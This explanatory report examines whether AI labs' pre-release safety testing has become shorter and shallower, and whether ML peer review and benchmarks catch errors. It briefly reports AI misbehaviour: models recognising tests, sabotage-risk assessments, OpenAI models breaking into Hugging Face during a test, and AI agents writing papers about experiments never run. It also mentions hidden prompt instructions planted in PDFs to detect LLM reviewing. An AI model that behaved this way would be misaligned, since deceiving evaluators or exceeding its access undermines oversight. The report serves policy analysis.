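Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to Windows Central, they found dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a one-week test might well have missed them. The six-month figure comes from people who were complaining in 2025 that testing had become too short. They may remember the earlier testing as better than it was, and testers may not have worked throughout the six months.

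By spring 2024, OpenAI had a written protocol for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and GPT-4o was the first major model to go through it. Testers completed the protocol in one week, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal republished. Three people told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet it. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

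This is the best-supported case in the record, because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week. He said that was long enough, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". His team had rehearsed the tests and hired human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

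The protocol was also only part of the testing. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-4o that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to expose its faults, worked on versions of it from early March to late June. The time outside testers had before launch therefore fell from about six months for GPT-4 to about two months for GPT-4o, not to a week.

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people who said that OpenAI had recently given testers just days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that report, adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the model was o3, and some testers had less than a week with it. One of them said that testing had been more thorough when the technology "was less important". If these accounts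 are right, OpenAI broke its promise of more testing time within a year of making it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Axios doesn't say which companies' models they were testing, or how many other evaluators had enough time. These accounts are good evidence that some tests have become very short. They are poor evidence of how long tests are on average, because people with a complaint are more likely to talk to a reporter.

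OpenAI has since said that it is slowing down. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now requires safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and that its new requirements delay releases. It has also held some models back. The decline may therefore have stopped at OpenAI, but the company gives no figure in days to compare with the earlier ones.

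### Late and missing system cards

A short test is harder to criticise if the developer reports it late or not at all. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes work that continued until late June, so people had been using the model for at least a month before they could read the card. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had no technical safety report, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary source that cites an OpenAI statement.

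The company's rules allow such gaps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. Exempting minor updates may be sensible, but outsiders can't check whether an update is minor without some test results.

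### How much automation can make up for

OpenAI defends shorter tests mainly on the grounds that more of the testing is now automated. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it has built automated evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases, and that experts still carry out "deep dives" to check that these evaluations measure the right things.

Testers given one week instead of six months would have to work about 26 times as fast to have the same chance of finding a fault. Suppose that a fault takes them two months to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it on any day. Without working faster, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in six months but only an 11 per cent chance in one week.

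A 26-fold gain is easy to believe for questions that a computer can ask and mark, but much harder to believe for an expert's search for untried attacks or a study in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. Automation therefore compensates for shorter testing periods mainly where testers already know what they are looking for.

OpenAI's rules also don't guarantee that the slower work happens. Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests, and OpenAI sets a warning score for each test in advance. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that nothing more is needed. A dangerous ability that the automated tests don't cover could then go unnoticed, although the group can ask for a deep dive at any time.

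Automated tests can also be too simple. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic researchers argued in November 2026 that a single question may not show how a model behaves in a long conversation. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but agree after the user rephrases it several times. A developer could run thousands of single-question tests in an afternoon without discovering this.

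### What outside evaluators can reach

The evaluators who spoke to Axios often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and they could send only a limited number of requests. METR needs about a thousand runs to measure a single time horizon, so a limit like this can prevent a thorough test even when evaluators have weeks to do it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks tests are short and access is poor because developers don't have to let evaluators in. "You have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. An evaluator who demands another two weeks may not be invited back.

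Testers may also receive a different model from the one the public gets, because developers often give them a *checkpoint*, a version saved before training has finished. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former OpenAI employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Testing a checkpoint lets evaluators start earlier, but they have to rely on the developer's word that later training changed nothing important.

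The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had run one of its most demanding tests only on older models. In this test, researchers retrain a model on specialised data, such as biology, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. The company replied that no common standard required such tests. Its own framework, updated the same month, mentions retraining as a step for when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. That is a reasonable priority, since the public can't freely retrain a closed model, but it doesn't address the risk that someone steals the weights and retrains the model.

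Some evaluators gained much better access in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some of the same checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as OpenAI's own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.

The agreements still limit what the evaluators can tell the public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in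 September.

### What METR found wanting in Anthropic's evidence

Testing can become shallower even when developers are not rushed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead.

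The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so people who put the chance at 1 per cent or 45 per cent had to choose the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

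Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of these conversations. Because Anthropic sought out people whose answers suggested more risk, any changes were likely to be in its favour.

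METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The most reassuring evidence therefore came from public use, and testing before release could not have supplied it.

In March 2026, METR had reached a similar judgement about another Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks.

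The evidence had weakened quickly. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4 reasonably complete and strong enough to support Anthropic's conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 often made clear mistakes when working alone for more than tens of minutes. Developers can't rely on that argument for long, because models are improving so fast.

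METR began its official review of the research section on 6 March and sent Anthropic a draft on 14 April. Opus 4.6 was already public when the review began, so the review couldn't have changed the decision to release the model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. METR wants to stop agreeing to general vetoes like this in future. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had no such review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, could have asked for one but didn't.

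### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers have also added provisions about competition to their safety frameworks. OpenAI did so in April 2025, announcing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism.

The framework itself sets stricter conditions than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then change its safeguards in the relevant area only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer," and share information to prove that they are.

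OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards achieve less once an unprotected model is available elsewhere, because a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses to help can use the other model. This is a fair point about a single request, but it's less convincing as a general rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Five others then relax their safeguards, and each adds an independent chance of 1 per cent. Each of the five could call its own addition small, but together they would raise the total to over 14 per cent.

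If two developers both kept a promise to stay more protective than their rival, they couldn't drag each other's safeguards down, because neither could drop below the other. But OpenAI's promise sets no absolute minimum. If the least careful developer had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise with safeguards that were only slightly better, provided it also judged that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise.

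Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. The policy had been a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops that language and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

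The company calls this a collective-action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. Semafor reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

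Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's earlier promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In both versions, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them. Under the new policy, it promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other developers strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

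Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match a rival's better ones if the cost is similar. But they worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

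Another of Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy was that the old one discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. METR's criticisms of the staff survey show how easily such a motive could affect a decision that rests on judgement, although they don't show that it influenced Anthropic. The new policy reduces that motive, so it may make Anthropic more candid in its testing while making its response to bad results weaker.

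OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy both concern safeguards, not the length of tests, so they aren't evidence that rivalry shortened any test. They do show that competition affects what these companies are willing to promise. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but it weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, as developers can in the assurance game.

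### Is competition the cause?

Rivalry is one of several possible reasons for shorter or shallower tests. They predict different things:

| Explanation | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Tests get shorter when a rival has just released a model or is about to |
| Costlier tests | Evaluators with small budgets run fewer tests, whatever rivals do |
| Saturated benchmarks | Testers learn less from the results, even when they have plenty of time |
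| Models that recognise tests | Good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour in use |
| Smaller, more frequent releases | Less testing per release, but as much for each gain in capability |

The evidence that rivalry causes rushed testing comes mainly from insiders. The Decoder reports that sources blamed OpenAI's haste on a wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Testers would know whether they were rushed, but they might only be guessing why. OpenAI's leaders set GPT-4o's launch date before the tests began, which shows that a deadline constrained the testing. But a company without close rivals might also set a firm date to please customers or investors.

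Cost limits what evaluators can do by themselves. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. Ten flaws at the higher price would cost $1 million, or less than 0.002 per cent of Anthropic's reported $65 billion in annual revenue. A leading developer could easily pay for the test, so cost doesn't explain why developers don't help evaluators.

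Saturated benchmarks and models' ability to detect tests are better explanations for the loss of depth. They account for most of the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's evidence, and a developer with no rivals would face them too. Competition makes both problems worse, because a developer with no close rivals could wait for evaluators to build harder tests.

Smaller improvements between releases could justify some of the reduction in testing time. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Suppose a developer used to release one model a year after six months of testing. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, that is 13 days of testing for each point. If the developer now releases a model every eight weeks, each one gains about 2 points, so keeping the old ratio would take four weeks of testing, not a few days.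 Even a small gain can matter a great deal if it takes a model past a dangerous threshold.

Rivalry therefore probably shortened some of OpenAI's tests, and it may have encouraged the frequent releases. But much of the loss of depth would have happened anyway, because models improved faster than the tests did. A rule that gave every evaluator another month would help with shortened testing but do much less to help the tests keep pace with the models.

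### Risks that arise before release

Testing before release made sense when a model could do little harm until the public used it. Developers now give unreleased models tools, access to computer systems and long tasks to do on their own. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad goals would do damage during training or internal tests.

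A longer test before release can add to this danger. If a developer spends six months testing a model while thousands of employees use it, the company's own systems are exposed to the model for longer, even though the public is protected. The employees can also use the model to build its successor, so the delay may not slow development much, even if outsiders see it as caution.

OpenAI's 2025 framework focused on release. A model at its "High" level generally needed safeguards against misuse before public release, and only a model at the "Critical" level needed them throughout development. Models with High cyber capabilities were an exception, as OpenAI needed safeguards against these models acting on their own before using them internally at large scale. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that internal development and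 testing become riskier as models become more capable. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

Outside scrutiny has also started to become less tied to releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their companies. METR examined a fixed four-week period instead of waiting for a launch, so it didn't have to finish before a release date.

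*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a more demanding proposal, which is to require a minimum wait before internal use. Developers would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90. They could continue training in the meantime, because a ban on training would give them a reason to submit fewer versions. The fingerprint would also help with the dispute over checkpoints, since it would prove whether testers had the same version that the company later used.

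### The records that would settle it

A few anonymous accounts can't show how testing has changed across the industry. Researchers would need the same records for every major model from several developers:

- the dates when testers received each version, when employees began to use the model and when the public could
- a fingerprint of each version, to show whether testers had the final one
- the hours that experts spent and the computing power that automated tests used
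- what the testers could examine, from a capped connection to the weights themselves
- each serious fault, when somebody found it and what the developer did about it
- the planned and actual end of testing, and when the company set its launch date

Knowing when tests were planned to end would help to separate rivalry from the other explanations for shorter testing. When a competitor unexpectedly releases a strong model, other developers already have tests under way. If those tests end earlier than planned, and tests at other times don't, rivalry is the likely reason, because benchmark saturation and the price of testing don't change suddenly when a rival launches a model.

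Depth is harder to record than time, but developers could measure part of it by planting faults. Suppose a developer trains 20 hidden faults into a copy of a model, and testers who don't know about them find 12 of them and 30 real faults. If the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, the testers are catching about 60 per cent, and the model has around 50 real faults. A one-week test that caught as large a share of the faults as a six-month test would support OpenAI's claim about automation.

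A company on an eight-week cycle releases only six or seven models a year, so researchers would need several years of records from several companies. Developers could shorten the wait by publishing the dates for models they have already released, starting with GPT-4.

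## Whether peer review and benchmarks still catch errors in AI research

Anyone who tests an AI model relies on methods that other researchers have published, such as ways to measure a skill or protect private data. If those methods are wrong, testing the model for longer before release won't help much. Many of these methods first appear at the conferences NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In computer science, a conference paper is a full publication, and researchers often value it as highly as a journal article.

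### How a conference reviews a paper

The three conferences work in much the same way. NeurIPS (2026) describes its process in a handbook:

1. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages. They can add appendices, data and code.
2. Reviewers say which papers they would like to read, and the organisers match them to papers.
3. Each reviewer writes an assessment and scores the paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).
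4. An area chair, who manages a group of papers, tells the authors which criticisms matter most.
5. The authors reply and discuss the paper with the reviewers. They can report new results but can't submit a revised paper.
6. The reviewers and the area chair confer in private. The area chair then agrees on a decision with a senior area chair.

Nobody in the peer review process has to run the code or repeat an experiment. NeurIPS reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, and ICML excuses its reviewers from reading appendices, where authors often put proofs and experimental details. On the NeurIPS form, reviewers can say they are "fairly confident" while also saying they did not check the math carefully.

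Reviewers also have little time. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers for ICLR 2025 had three weeks to write their reviews and were busiest in the last two days. After authors replied to their reviews, 75 per cent of scores stayed the same, 23 per cent rose and about 1 per cent fell.

A reviewer may raise a paper's score even when the authors haven't answered the criticism. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the discussion, then stayed silent or critical in private.

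### More papers for each reviewer

Submissions have grown very quickly. The counts below come from the conferences and from researchers who study them, and they don't all include the same types of paper.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020), 15,671 (2024) | 21,575 (2025) |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) |
| ICLR | 1,013 (2018), 7,405 (2024), 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) |

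The ICLR figure for 2018 is from Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference statistics.

Submissions to ICLR rose by 68 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while the number of reviewers rose by 18 per cent, from 18,325 to 21,674, according to an ICLR fact sheet (2026). In its account of the 2026 process, ICLR counts 76,139 reviews, or about 3.5 for each listed reviewer, compared with 2.6 a year earlier. However, ICLR doubled its number of area chairs, so each had slightly fewer papers.

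ICML had about 14 submissions per area chair in 2026. One area chair, who had 16, writes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026) that this was substantially more than at any earlier conference and that it was hard to find the time.

The NeurIPS organisers say that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people will handle a paper, and that new topics can grow faster than the supply of experts. Research on the newest AI systems is the most likely to have this problem.

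The acceptance rate at NeurIPS has stayed near a quarter, so the number of accepted papers has grown with submissions. Even if reviewers let through the same share of flawed papers as before, more flawed papers are being published.

### Would another committee agree?

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits the experiment and reports that the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted.

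In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with about a tenth of all submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers.

To judge that figure, suppose both committees accepted papers by lottery, each with probability *a*. They would disagree with probability

2*a*(1 − *a*),

because either committee could be the one that accepts. With the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent, this gives 35 per cent. The real committees therefore did better than a lottery, but they removed only about a third of its disagreement.

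The 23 per cent disagreement rate understates how much acceptance depended on which committee reviewed a paper, because both committees rejected most papers. In half of the disagreements, or 11.5 per cent of all papers, one committee accepted a paper that the other rejected. That committee accepted 22.7 per cent of all papers, so the other would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

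Some of the disagreement concerned borderline papers. The 2021 area chairs could mark a decision as one the organisers might reverse. The disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent if decisions that differed only in this way count as agreement.

The experiments show that acceptance is a weak sign that a paper is better than a rejected one. They don't measure how many accepted papers are wrong, since two committees can miss the same mistake, or disagree about a correct paper because only one finds it important. The results from 2014 and 2021 are close, so there is no sign that reviewing became more arbitrary in those seven years. But NeurIPS has more than doubled in size since 2021, and the experiments can't show how that growth has affected reviewing.

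In a small experiment at a large machine-learning conference, researchers inserted a flaw into a submission, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The paper also reports that GPT-4 could find certain flaws. If each reviewer has a 1-in-79 chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that at least one of four independent reviewers notices it is 5 per cent. An inserted flaw may be harder to find than a typical one, so this isn't an estimate for all errors, but the result is worrying because many readers treat peer review as a check on correctness.

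### The ICML experiment with language models

Reviewers with more papers to read have more reason to ask a language model for help. ICML banned this in 2025, then tried two policies in 2026. The conservative policy banned any use of language models. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work, or to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

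Kim and colleagues worked with the organisers to make two randomised comparisons. One began with 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy. The organisers moved a random tenth of them, 1,686 papers, to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one:

| Average outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Paper score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
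| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality of review (area chair's rating, standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and quality were statistically significant, and both were small. Longer reviews tended to get higher ratings, and adjusting for length halved the difference in quality.

The other comparison used reviews of the same papers under both policies. The organisers randomly assigned policies to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either, and Kim and colleagues examined 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The permissive group again wrote slightly more, by 199 characters on average, but its scores, confidence and quality ratings were almost identical to the conservative group's.

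These results are more reassuring about the policies than about language models, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way the policy banned. They often blamed their workload or said the boundaries were unclear. The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught, and others may not have admitted breaking the rules, even anonymously.

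To catch reviewers who broke the rules, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the PDF files that told a language model to include two unusual phrases in its output. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model. This method caught 398 people who were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own, and ICML rejected 497 submissions as a result. It flagged only about 1.5 per cent of reviews under the conservative policy, far fewer than the survey suggests.

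Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48 per cent of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35 per cent under the permissive policy. So the policy did change behaviour, but perhaps in only about 13 reviews in 100.

That limits what the experiment can rule out. For paper scores, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the policy runs from −0.067 to 0.071 points. If the policy changed the use of language models in only 13 per cent of reviews, the effect in those reviews could be almost eight times those limits, or about half a point on the six-point scale. The survey suggests a much bigger difference in use (22.5 against 91.5 per cent), which would limit the effect to about a tenth of a point. But those groups include people who chose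 their own policy. Pangram can also mistake polished human writing for machine writing, so neither figure is precise.

Kim and colleagues used area chairs' ratings of reviews and didn't measure whether language models helped reviewers find mistakes. An area chair may give a high rating to a long, well-written review that misses a fatal error. In the survey, 41 per cent of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a language model to check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor banned. NeurIPS planned its own experiment for 2026, in which each reviewer could use a language model on some papers but not on others. Area chairs will again rate the reviews, so this experiment may not measure whether reviewers find more mistakes either.

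### When machines write the papers

The number of papers that AI wrote is hard to establish. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis of submissions to ICLR 2026, in which 9 per cent of the papers were more than half AI-generated and 61 per cent were mostly or entirely human-written. The share of AI-generated text is weak evidence of a paper's quality, since a scientist can use AI to describe a careful experiment in better English.

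A more worrying possibility is that a machine can produce a convincing paper without doing sound research. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of two automated research systems for faults such as leaked test data and results chosen after the fact. Auditors who saw only the finished papers judged correctly 53.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent when they could also see records of how the system had done the work. The researchers constructed the set of papers for the test, so the figures may differ for real submissions. But the comparison suggests that conferences could catch more faults by asking for experiment logs than by asking reviewers to read the papers more carefully.

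Automating peer review as well could make matters worse. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and automated reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of them. Some reviewers noted possible dishonesty but still gave a score high enough for acceptance. The AAAI instructions for 2026 describe a more cautious pilot, in which an AI-generated review without a score supplements two human reviews.

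Workload could connect these problems, as it does in Liu and colleagues' model of authors and reviewers. If *x* is the share of low-effort papers, a reviewer's advantage from being superficial is *γ* + *κx*, where *κ* measures how much such papers add to the burden of careful reviewing. With invented values of −1 for *γ* and 2 for *κ*, reviewers do better by being superficial once more than half of papers are low-effort.

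In the earlier example from this model, low-effort papers became worthwhile for authors once more than a quarter of reviews were superficial. A community above both thresholds gets steadily more careless, and one below both gets more careful. For a community above only one, the outcome depends partly on whether authors or reviewers change their habits faster. This gives conferences a reason to act early, and a temporary supply of extra reviewers could have a lasting effect. Nobody has measured the thresholds or determined which side of them AI research is on.

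### Faults in the tests themselves

A reviewer who checks every calculation in a paper may still accept a false claim if the benchmark behind it is faulty. Developers also use benchmark scores to decide whether a model is dangerous, so the same faults can affect safety decisions.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from open-source software. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after human programmers had screened out bad problems.

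In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 coding benchmark problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems alone make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

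One of the faulty problems is to make the diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, use the type labels that programmers put in their code. The hidden tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description. A model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. A model that passes has either guessed the name or remembered it from the published solution, so a higher score on problems like this may be evidence of memorisation.

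Mathematics benchmarks have a similar problem, although a correct answer should be easier to define. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems. The update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A wrong answer in the key makes a strong model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous if someone uses the score to show that a model lacks an ability.

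A benchmark with a perfect answer key can also measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the *construct validity* of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. A reasoning test with long, confusing questions, for example, might mostly measure reading. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small difference in scores was due to chance.

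Companies can exploit chance differences in scores by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that published only that score would seem to have made progress when it had made none. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, and fresh votes after a release can reduce this kind of error. Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly a sensible way to develop a product. The score is misleading only if readers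 don't know how many versions the company tested.

### How long mistakes last

All of these benchmark problems are public because somebody looked for them and published what they found. OpenAI published its audit about 18 months after it released SWE-bench Verified. Research papers have sometimes been corrected even faster, as examples from Schaeffer and colleagues show:

| Original work | What critics later reported | When |
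|---|---|---|
| ICML 2022 award winner on protecting private data | The method gave no more privacy than a simple alternative | 2022 |
| ICML 2023 award winner on training without manual tuning | Its main contribution was already eight years old | 2023 |
| 2018 *Nature* paper on brain-like navigation in neural networks | The researchers had built in the patterns that seemed to emerge naturally | 2022 |
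| Deep reinforcement learning papers, up to six years old | Many new methods were not the improvements they had seemed | 2021 |

These cases suggest that people still check AI research. Prominent papers attract critics, and shared code and data make errors easier for them to find. But the cases are also evidence that peer review doesn't reliably filter out mistakes, since some were in papers that the organisers had chosen for awards.

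The table leaves out mistakes that nobody has found, so it can't show how long a typical mistake lasts. Schaeffer and colleagues also chose the examples to support a proposal, and some of them wrote critiques listed in the table. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal and that there may be two sides to each dispute.

Critics of a conference paper can struggle to reach its readers because there is no official way to correct it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique of a well-known paper on fooling image classifiers; the critique has received 2 per cent as many citations as the paper. One author of Doc2Vec, a method with nearly 14,000 citations, has said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments across the internet.

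### Three reforms

Reviewers have only weeks to find a flaw. With the section for refutations that Schaeffer and colleagues propose, a critic could spend a year looking for one and earn a respected publication. The original authors could take part in the review, which would give them a fairer hearing than an argument on social media. NeurIPS has taken a small step in this direction by letting authors label a paper "Negative Results", though it warns that the bar for such papers will be high.

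This is probably the best of the three reforms, because it rewards work that reviewing leaves out. But its coverage will be uneven, because critics will get more attention for refuting a famous paper than for checking an obscure one, even if engineers are using the obscure paper's method in a safety test.

*Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) proposes rewarding reviewers with points they could spend at several conferences. A standard review might earn 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer another 3. Researchers could spend 5 points to skip an assignment, 50 to request another expert for a disputed paper, or 100 on free registration. Zhong argues that conferences now have few options between politely asking for better reviews and rejecting a careless reviewer's own papers, a penalty so severe that they seldom use it. NeurIPS applied it in 11 cases in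 2025, and the computer-vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers under it that year.

Credits for reviewers would probably get more reviews finished on time. Whether they would improve error-checking depends on what reviewers get credit for. At ICML, each additional 1,000 characters in a paper's reviews was associated with a noticeably higher quality rating, and a language model can write 1,000 characters in seconds. A scheme that relied on these ratings could therefore reward padding. Conferences could avoid this by giving extra credit for finding a specific error that the area chair confirms, or for rerunning an experiment.

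Limits on submissions are a direct way to reduce the workload, but Zhong doubts they would do much. The most prolific person at ICLR 2025 was named on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. If a conference allowed ten papers per person, senior researchers could take their names off some papers and their teams could still submit them.

Resubmission is a bigger loophole. Suppose a flawed paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance each time it is submitted. After five attempts, the chance that it has been accepted somewhere is 41 per cent, and each attempt takes up another group of reviewers' time. A limit on how often authors can resubmit a paper without fixing known faults would therefore help more than a limit on submissions per person. Conferences would have to share their reviews to enforce it, and they would need an appeal process, since the NeurIPS experiments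 show that rejection is often bad luck.

### A study that would measure the error rate

The existing evidence doesn't show what share of published AI papers are wrong. To estimate that, researchers would have to try to reproduce a random sample of papers rather than ones that already look suspicious.

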